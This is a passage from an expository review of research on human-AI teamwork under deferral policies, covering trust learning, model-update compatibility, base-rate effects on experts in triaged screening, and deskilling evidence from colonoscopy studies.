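The operator can also choose what to show. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an earlier system that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When it favours the person, it either withholds the AI's recommendation or reveals it only after she has made her own judgement. Waiting until then preserves a record of her unaided judgement, which would also help anyone who later retrains the policy. However, changing the message won't remove every reaction, because the mix of deferred cases can itself affect accuracy, as Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same*.

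### Deferral can change how people treat later advice

Some systems advise on certain cases and defer on others, and experiencing deferral may affect how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions each. The AI advised one group on all eight decisions but withheld advice from the other group on two, chosen at random, in the middle of the session. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

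Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, those who had experienced abstention accepted the advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had not. Among everyone else, acceptance rates were 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of abstention differed significantly between these two sets of people (p = 0.016). Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. In their account, people who trust their own judgement find it tiring to keep reconciling it with someone else's, and fewer recommendations mean less of that work.

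Another possible explanation is that confident people in the comparison group tired of an adviser that contradicted good decisions. In cases where the first group received no advice, the comparison group received a recommendation to switch to a different good option, even if the participant had already chosen well. The participants were also members of the public, and "expert" here means someone who feels expert. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone will react to deferral in the same way. In a department with confident senior staff and hesitant juniors, acceptance of the AI's advice could rise in one group and fall in the other.

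### Learning when to rely on a model

All of these experiments measured people's first encounter with a system, which lasted less than an hour. Someone who works with a model for months can learn when it tends to be right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people learn this by asking 200 participants to judge 50 times whether an AI's answer was correct. Participants saw only the answer and the AI's stated confidence, since the researchers designed the underlying task (which colour of dot was more numerous) to be impossible. After each judgement, participants found out whether they had been right.

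The AI was correct half the time, and its confidence was misleading in different ways for different groups.

| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned within a few minutes to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. They found it much harder to correct for an AI whose confidence was reversed. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of participants failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

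Li and Steyvers explain the results with a simple model of learning. A person converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into her own estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number $b$ is her general trust in the AI and $w$ is how much attention she pays to its confidence. After each trial she adjusts both numbers in proportion to her error $g-v$, where $g=1$ if the AI was right and $g=0$ if it was wrong. She adjusts $w$ more the further the stated confidence was from 50%.

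A few confident errors by the AI are enough to change how a participant responds to it. In the fitted model, the average participant began with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$, so when the AI claimed 90% confidence, she put its chance of being right at about 89%. If it was wrong, the learning rates estimated for the overconfident AI would lower $b$ to 0.19 and $w$ to 0.59, and she would put its chance at about 82% the next time it claimed 90%.

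This kind of learning depends on feedback, which Li and Steyvers gave immediately after every trial. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a film showed cancer, or may never find out. Under strict deferral, she also doesn't see the cases the model keeps, so she can't learn from its successes and failures on them. Jabbour and colleagues mention Li and Steyvers's result as a possible reason why experienced clinicians coped better with deferral, but 50 trials with instant feedback are very different from clinical practice. The radiologists who came to reject fewer of the AI's blood-clot flags may have developed well-founded trust or more automation bias.

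### How a better model can make the team worse

What people learn about a model may not hold after the model is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a model's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she continues to trust its predictions about them when she no longer should.

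A game played by online workers tested the idea. An AI labelled objects as defective or not, and the worker could accept the label or choose a "compute" option, which was certain to be right but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every label would break even. To do better, the worker had to learn where the AI went wrong, for instance on all blue squares.

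After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers received an update that raised their AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Their scores improved if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new errors, they scored lower than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

Updating an AI can sharply reduce a worker's earnings even when it makes the AI more accurate. A worker who has learned the old AI's weaknesses accepts the 80 correct labels in every 100 and earns $3.20. The updated AI is 5 percentage points more accurate, but in the worst case its 15 errors all fall among the objects on which she has learned to trust the AI. If she keeps to her habits, she accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents.

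Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}$$

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. Ordinary retraining can score far lower. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. No people relied on the predictions in this part of the study, which used only datasets.

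They address this by adding a penalty to the training loss for errors on cases the old model got right, which gives those cases extra weight. Developers can usually gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but pushing for full compatibility sacrifices much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to individual users. It used categories of records, such as husbands and wives, as stand-ins for users, and the gains varied widely between categories.

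Both papers concern AI that gives advice. Under deferral, the expert doesn't accept or reject the model's answers, but she may still learn what a deferral usually means. If most of the films a radiologist receives contain one kind of subtle fracture, she will probably start looking for it first. If the model is then updated to handle those fractures and defer something else, her habit will no longer suit the films she receives. An operator who updates the model should therefore expect the expert's accuracy to change too, even if the staff stay the same and the new model does better in every test that doesn't involve people.

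### Months of use in child protection

The longest record of professionals adjusting to a model comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from the 19 months before the change with those from the 17 months after, covering 11,802 reports.

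Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county had resources for no more, but they chose different reports. The share investigated among reports the model rated highest risk rose from 58% to 71%. This share jumped in the month the tool arrived and stayed high. A policy trained on records from before August 2016 would have mispredicted staff decisions from the first weeks of the tool's use. Some of the increase came from a rule attached to the tool, which required a supervisor's approval to turn down a report with a very high score. The study has no comparison group, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other change in policy or in the type of calls that could explain the jump.

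A technical fault then allowed a test of automation bias, because the tool had miscalculated its inputs for some reports and displayed the wrong score. Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the score blindly, the two rates would have been the same. When the tool wrongly called for an investigation, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 66% across all cases where it called for one. They still had the call and the county's records, and evidently used them. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the very top of the scale.

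The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also had information beyond the AI's scores, yet they followed wrong predictions often enough that their accuracy fell by 12 points. One difference is that the hotline staff could consult records with the correct values of the inputs the tool had got wrong. When the AI misjudged a difficult patient, the clinicians had no document that gave the right answer.

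In a later randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams of social workers in another US county could consult a similar tool for a random selection of families from a sample of 4,681. They looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, while the total number of investigations did not change. Unlike the staff in Allegheny County, these workers did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool freed them to discuss things it didn't cover, such as recent changes in a family. Most of the benefit came from complex reports, including those where the workers had expressed uncertainty.

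Here experts improved on hard cases without agreeing more with the model. An operator who tracked agreement would have missed this, and a policy using the experts' old accuracy would defer too few hard cases to them. The trial probably understates any lasting change in the workers because it randomised families rather than staff, so workers could also apply anything they learned from the tool to families in the comparison group.

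De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the question of how staff turnover affects reactions to the AI, which neither study could answer. The Allegheny staff had learned to read the county's records before there was a score, and this may be why they noticed when the score was wrong. People hired later will have worked with the tool from their first day. As they replace the original staff, the workforce's reaction to the AI could change again, even if the model stays the same.

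## What happens when the AI changes the mix of cases experts see?

When a model takes the routine cases, the mix of cases left for the expert changes, even if she sees no score and isn't told that a case was deferred. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 films in the X-ray service show the abnormality, and the model keeps 700 routine films that include only 10 of those. The other 90 are among the expert's 300 films, so the base rate (the share of cases in which the condition is present) rises from 10% to 30% in her queue.

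Her films are also harder on average and arrive in a different order. When she read every film, she saw an average of nine healthy films between abnormal ones, and now she sees two or three. The film after a hard one used to be hard 30% of the time, and now it always is.

A policy can lower the base rate too. If an algorithm removes the posts that most obviously break a platform's rules, violations may make up a smaller share of the posts that human moderators see.

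Her overall accuracy falls because she no longer sees the easy films. That alone doesn't make the policy wrong, but the policy does go wrong if the new mix changes how she judges the same film.

### Telling cases apart and deciding when to say yes

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from her threshold for saying yes. It assumes that each film gives the expert an impression of how abnormal it is, written as a number $x$. Across films, $x$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for healthy films and at $d'$ for abnormal ones. The larger $d'$ is, the less the two curves overlap and the better she can tell the films apart. Psychologists call $d'$ sensitivity, but doctors use that word for the share of diseased patients a test catches.

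The expert calls a film abnormal when $x$ exceeds her threshold $t$. If $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, she finds a share $H$ of the abnormal films and raises false alarms on a share $F$ of the healthy ones:

$$H=\Phi(d'-t),\qquad F=\Phi(-t)$$

Researchers run this backwards to estimate both quantities from a person's answers. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

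Here $c$ is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so a positive $c$ means the expert leans towards saying no.

If misses and false alarms are equally costly, she should say yes whenever the film is more likely abnormal than healthy. The odds that it is abnormal are the odds before she looks, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ for a base rate $\pi$, multiplied by $e^{d'x-d'^2/2}$, which measures how strongly $x$ favours abnormality. The best threshold is where the product equals 1:

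$$t^*=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

For an expert with $d'=2$, this gives the following results.

| | Base rate 10%, best threshold | Base rate 30%, best threshold | Base rate 30%, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $t$ | 2.10 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| Abnormal films found | 46% | 72% | 46% |
| False alarms on healthy films | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 86.1% | 82.6% |
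| Errors per 1,000 films | 70 | 139 | 174 |

Her discrimination is the same in all three columns. An operator who saw her accuracy fall from 93% to 86% might think she had become a worse reader, when she had adapted perfectly to a queue with more disease.

If she doesn't adapt, she makes about 36 more errors per thousand films than she needs to. She raises 13 false alarms instead of 54, but misses 162 abnormal films instead of 85. If she adjusts slowly, most of the extra errors come early. Once her threshold has moved halfway, she makes only about 10 more errors per thousand than the minimum.

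Removing easy films probably lowers $d'$ as well, because the healthy films that remain look more like abnormal ones. If $d'$ fell to 1.5, even the best threshold would give only 80.6% accuracy at a base rate of 30%.

The change in threshold can also make the old routing wrong. If half the films of some kind are abnormal, she gets 72% of them right with her old threshold and 82% with the new one. If the model gets 75% right, a policy trained on her old records gives these films to the model, although she would now read them more accurately. On films that are rarely abnormal, the policy can make the opposite error and send her films that the model would now read more accurately. By these figures, the new threshold makes her more accurate on any kind of film with a base rate above about 19% and less accurate on the rest. Rerouting the films then changes the base rate in her queue again, so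 her accuracy and the best policy depend on each other.

This calculation assumes she applies one threshold to every film. An expert who already judged each kind of film by its own base rate would have no reason to change.

### Experiments with rare targets

Most of the evidence on base rates concerns what happens when targets become rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search displays somewhat like the X-ray images at airport security. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

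Changing the base rate mainly changes people's thresholds. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of a base rate between 1% and 30% with one between 40% and 60%. At the lower base rate, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher, while $d'$ did not differ reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Most of the low base rates were between 2% and 5%, so the studies provide less evidence about a change from 10% to 30%.

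Hurry seems to explain some of the misses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of everyday objects, and gave half a key for correcting their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% when half the displays contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. With the key, they rose only from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent". With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect. Participants also answered in under three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

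Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
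|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

Only the difference in misses was significant, not the difference in false alarms. All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. But in the laboratory the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers, so the base rate was not the only difference. The error rates also imply a $d'$ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a change of threshold alone would not change $d'$. With only 50 mammograms of each type, this difference may be due to chance.

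An earlier laboratory study by David Gur's group found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. It measured accuracy as the chance that a reader rates a diseased case as more suspicious than a healthy one, which doesn't depend on the reader's threshold. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) re-examined data from 14 readers to see whether their confidence ratings had changed. Evans and colleagues report that a reanalysis of the original data found such a change, consistent with a different threshold. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the low-prevalence effect, but it suggests that radiologists can still tell diseased cases from healthy ones when disease is rare.

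Telling radiologists how common abnormalities will be has had mixed effects. For *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (2016), Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues showed 13 trainees the same ten videos of the colon three times, saying that they came from populations where 20%, 50% or 80% of people had an abnormality. The trainees found 71% of the polyps when they expected 20%, 86% when they expected 50% and 75% when they expected 80%. Most other measures, including how quickly they looked at a polyp, did not change significantly. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) found that a higher expectation led to more false alarms among 33 radiologists reading 47 chest films.

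Expectations can also affect how long a case takes. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues asked 22 experienced radiologists to read 30 chest films, half of them abnormal. According to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, the radiologists in that study and a similar one spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal film when they expected few abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected many. If deferral also doubled an expert's time per film, handing 70% of the films to the model would save only 40% of her reading time.

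### Does the expert notice that the base rate has changed?

Deferral often raises the base rate, so the expert benefits only if she lowers her threshold. People can do this when the base rate changes within a session. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that thresholds tracked the share of displays containing a target while $d'$ stayed the same. But the adjustment lagged, so people used different thresholds at the same base rate depending on whether targets had been getting rarer or more common.

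Whether professionals adjust may depend on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) analysed results from 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, who looked for abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Each professional judged two series of 360 images, one with immediate feedback on every answer and one without. In both series, half of the first 120 images showed an abnormal cell, but only a fifth of the rest did. The professionals raised their thresholds once abnormal cells became rarer if they were getting feedback, but made no significant adjustment without it.

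Twelve of the professionals had the series with feedback first. When they began the second series, the share of abnormal cells rose from 20% to 50% and the feedback stopped, much like the change for an expert whose model has just removed many of the healthy cases. Their threshold for calling a cell abnormal stayed high ($c=0.55$, when 0 would have been best if both errors were equally bad) and did not change significantly over the next 120 images. If their $d'$ was about 1.6, roughly what the paper's regression implies for professionals, they would have missed about 40% of the abnormal cells, compared with 21% at the best threshold.

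Participants saw those 120 images in only minutes, and nobody told them that the base rate had changed. An expert who works with a deferral policy for months may well notice such a change. Lyu and colleagues point out that many large hospitals already have an automated analyser screen blood samples first, so technologists see a larger share of abnormal cells than the hospital as a whole does, and pathologists see an even larger share. They also describe an earlier experiment in which stating the base rate before each block was enough to shift the thresholds of both novices and experts. An operator could therefore tell experts how common the condition is in their new queue, which would take almost no effort.

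Giving feedback is harder when the true answer takes months to arrive. A service could mix in known cases and reveal the answers, but this has side effects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

Staff changes could make it harder to predict how experts will respond to a new mix of cases. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experienced practitioners demanded more evidence of a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more inclined to see one. If a department replaces senior readers with trainees, the same change in the base rate may move thresholds in the opposite direction.

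### Evidence from breast screening

The MASAI trial tested AI triage on more than 100,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

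In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. The table also includes detection and reading figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Its recall figures come from the trial's interim analysis of 80,033 women, as given in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

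| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

The rate of interval cancers met the trial's standard for being no worse than with double reading, but was not significantly lower. The share of cancers caught increased significantly (p = 0.031).

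In MASAI, the AI divided the mammograms into two groups with very different base rates of cancer, one read by a single radiologist and the other by two. This was not strictly a deferral policy, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI cut readings by 44%, to about 1.12 per woman instead of 2, so about 12% of mammograms must have had two readers. In Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the share was similar in Sweden, screening found cancer in nearly 5% of the mammograms with two readers and in about 0.1% of those with one. The low-prevalence effect would then be the greatest concern in the single-reader group, where no second radiologist could catch a miss.

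If it did cause more misses there, the rest of the arrangement made up for them. A lower threshold alone would have caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms, whereas specificity did not change. If we treat each arrangement as a single reader, $d'$ is about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without. The trial cannot show whether this improvement came from the AI's marks, from giving suspicious mammograms a second reader, from changes in how radiologists read, or from some combination of these.

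Like the social-work trial, MASAI randomised the people being assessed, not the staff, so a radiologist who read for both groups could have carried habits from one to the other. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, found this kind of carry-over in a laboratory. When two search tasks used similar-looking items, the base rate in one affected how people performed in the other. To measure a change in the radiologists themselves, a trial would have to randomise them, or test the same radiologists without AI before and after AI was introduced.

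Results from routine use point the same way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the use of AI in Germany, where two radiologists also read each mammogram. The European position paper reports that the German roll-out had an 18% higher detection rate and a 20% higher share of recalled women who had cancer. Together these imply that the recall rate fell by about 2%. In another evaluation that the position paper cites, detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and reading volume fell by 34%. Neither evaluation assigned women to AI at random, so differences between the women or their radiologists may explain part of the gains. The figures also describe whole programmes, so they don't show whether an individual radiologist's threshold or $d'$ changed.

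A different arrangement keeps the radiologists' original mix of cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send additional cases to a joint discussion. This keeps the radiologists' first readings comparable with their old records, but it doesn't reduce the number of mammograms they read.

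The study setting can affect whether the expert or the model seems more accurate. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI discriminated better than radiologists in reader studies, but only about as well as the original readings of consecutive women in screening programmes. A policy trained on readings from a reader study could therefore defer too few cases to radiologists.

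### Losing easy cases as comparison and rest

Easy cases may help an expert judge the hard ones by reminding her what normal looks like. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and not blue. When blue dots became rare and nobody gave feedback, people started calling more of the ambiguous dots blue. By analogy, a radiologist who no longer sees plainly healthy films might start to accept mildly abnormal ones as normal. This is speculative because the experiments made the target rarer, whereas removing healthy films would make abnormal ones more common. Lyu and colleagues also found no significant shift of this kind with blood cells.

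Easy positives also affect how long people search. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* controlled when a target appeared by inserting it while people were looking elsewhere. When targets appeared early, people gave up about 25% sooner on displays without a target than in a control experiment. If a model handles the abnormalities that are quick to spot, the expert may therefore search the remaining films for longer, which would take more of her time but could make her more thorough.

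The evidence that easy films give readers a rest is indirect. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that people's ability to detect targets declines faster during demanding tasks, including those where the target stands out less from its background. A queue of hard films is demanding in this way, but it is also shorter, so the net effect depends on how tiredness builds up.

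An operator could send some routine films back to the expert to restore part of the old mix. In the X-ray service, the model is 4 percentage points more accurate than the expert on routine films, so every 100 sent back would result in four fewer correct readings. To make up for each 100, her accuracy on the 300 hard films would have to rise by about 1.3 points, not counting the extra time she spends reading the routine ones.

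## Do experts lose or gain skill when AI takes over part of the work?

An expert who hands her routine cases to a model stops practising on them. Over months, this may change how well she reads those cases, and perhaps the ones she still receives. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had, and describes it as relatively easy to detect because earlier assessments show what the person could do. A newcomer who joins after the model has taken over the routine cases may never acquire the skill, and has no earlier record for comparison. Other people improve because the AI points out things they would have missed.

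*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Such fears are much more common than measurements of skill loss. The most detailed measurements come from colonoscopy, where the AI advises doctors but doesn't take cases away from them.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer.

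Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen during the examination. It switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared those unaided colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average career length was 27.6 years.

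| | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell in all four centres, and the fall remained significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, but doctors found only about 90 of these in total.

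The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the fall. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high rate drops back because part of it was luck.

### Other explanations for the fall

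The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, which should have raised the rate. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it may have missed some of this difference.

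Workload changed much more, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, not counting the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived, which the study excluded. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, notes that doctors may have paid less attention to each examination as a result. Inspection times would help to show whether they hurried, but the researchers didn't have them.

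The results with the AI switched on also make deskilling a less certain explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than before it was introduced. Perhaps their skill had declined too much for the AI to compensate, but more hurried examinations or healthier patients would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had already made the doctors in them worse at unaided colonoscopy.

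van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the study, accept that behaviour changed but interpret it as "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on spotting and more on examining the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. The letter considers this harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

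A detection rate also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a change in the doctor's threshold for calling something suspicious.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

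| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% to 31%, so the trial could have missed a loss of 5 points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss in that group.

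Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, deskilling might fade once the AI is gone. That would not help under a deferral policy, where experts work alongside the model indefinitely. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish study found no fall in advanced adenomas, so both results are compatible with a loss limited to small growths.

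A Japanese study did follow doctors who continued to use AI, and found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while the others showed no significant change. If exposure to AI alone caused the decline in the Polish study, these doctors should have declined too. But three years of extra experience could have offset some deskilling, and this study also lacked a group that never used AI.

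Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, object that doctors in the Japanese study found more of the serious growths when they worked without AI. They suggest that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The group argues that doctors would seldom need AI to notice such large lesions, so the gap probably comes from unmeasured differences between patients. If so, the two groups of patients were less alike than the matching was meant to make them.

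These studies may all be too short to show how disuse eventually affects skill. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks.

### Newcomers who never acquire the skill

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Qazinform reports that both groups finished the task, but the AI group scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group. The AI group had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, those who left most of the work to the AI had the most difficulty, and the engineers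 were learning a software library that was new to them. The experiment therefore measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of an existing skill.

Working professionals can stop learning too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

Strict deferral may be harder on newcomers than any of these arrangements, because it removes all the easy cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if AI handles most routine work and people see only complex exceptions, organisations lose the route by which juniors become experts. In the X-ray service, a new radiologist would start with the 300 hard films and might never learn the range of normal anatomy from the 700 routine ones. A policy trained on her predecessor's record would be based on the assumption that she reads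 the hard films at 88%, although her predecessor learned on the ordinary mix.

### When people learn from the AI

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but there is no clear evidence that they kept any of the gain. Other trainees may have kept some of theirs. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), which found that using AI during initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The reply also suggests that the strong Japanese doctors may have learned skills from the AI and used them in the rooms without it.

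People may learn more if they decide before seeing the AI's answer. But this difference in timing can't explain why the colonoscopy results differ, because in Poland, Norway and Japan the AI marked growths while the doctor was still searching.

Such a mark can improve a doctor's skill or weaken it. If she has already looked at that part of the bowel, the mark gives her immediate feedback on what she missed. If she waits for marks to appear, she practises searching less. The coding experiment fits this account, since the engineers who engaged actively with the problem did better than those who handed it to the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the active ones may have been more motivated.

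Explanations might help as well, but none of the colonoscopy studies compared AI that explains its marks with AI that doesn't.

Under strict deferral, the expert sees no AI output on her own cases, so she can neither become dependent on it nor learn from it. An operator could show her the model's reading after she has recorded her own, and the true answer once it is known. Li and Steyvers found that people who got immediate feedback quickly learned when to trust an AI, but not how to do its task.

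### How routing and practice affect each other

A deferral policy assigns cases by accuracy, which for an expert depends partly on practice. If she gets fewer cases of some kind, she may become less accurate on them, and at the next retraining the policy will send her even fewer.

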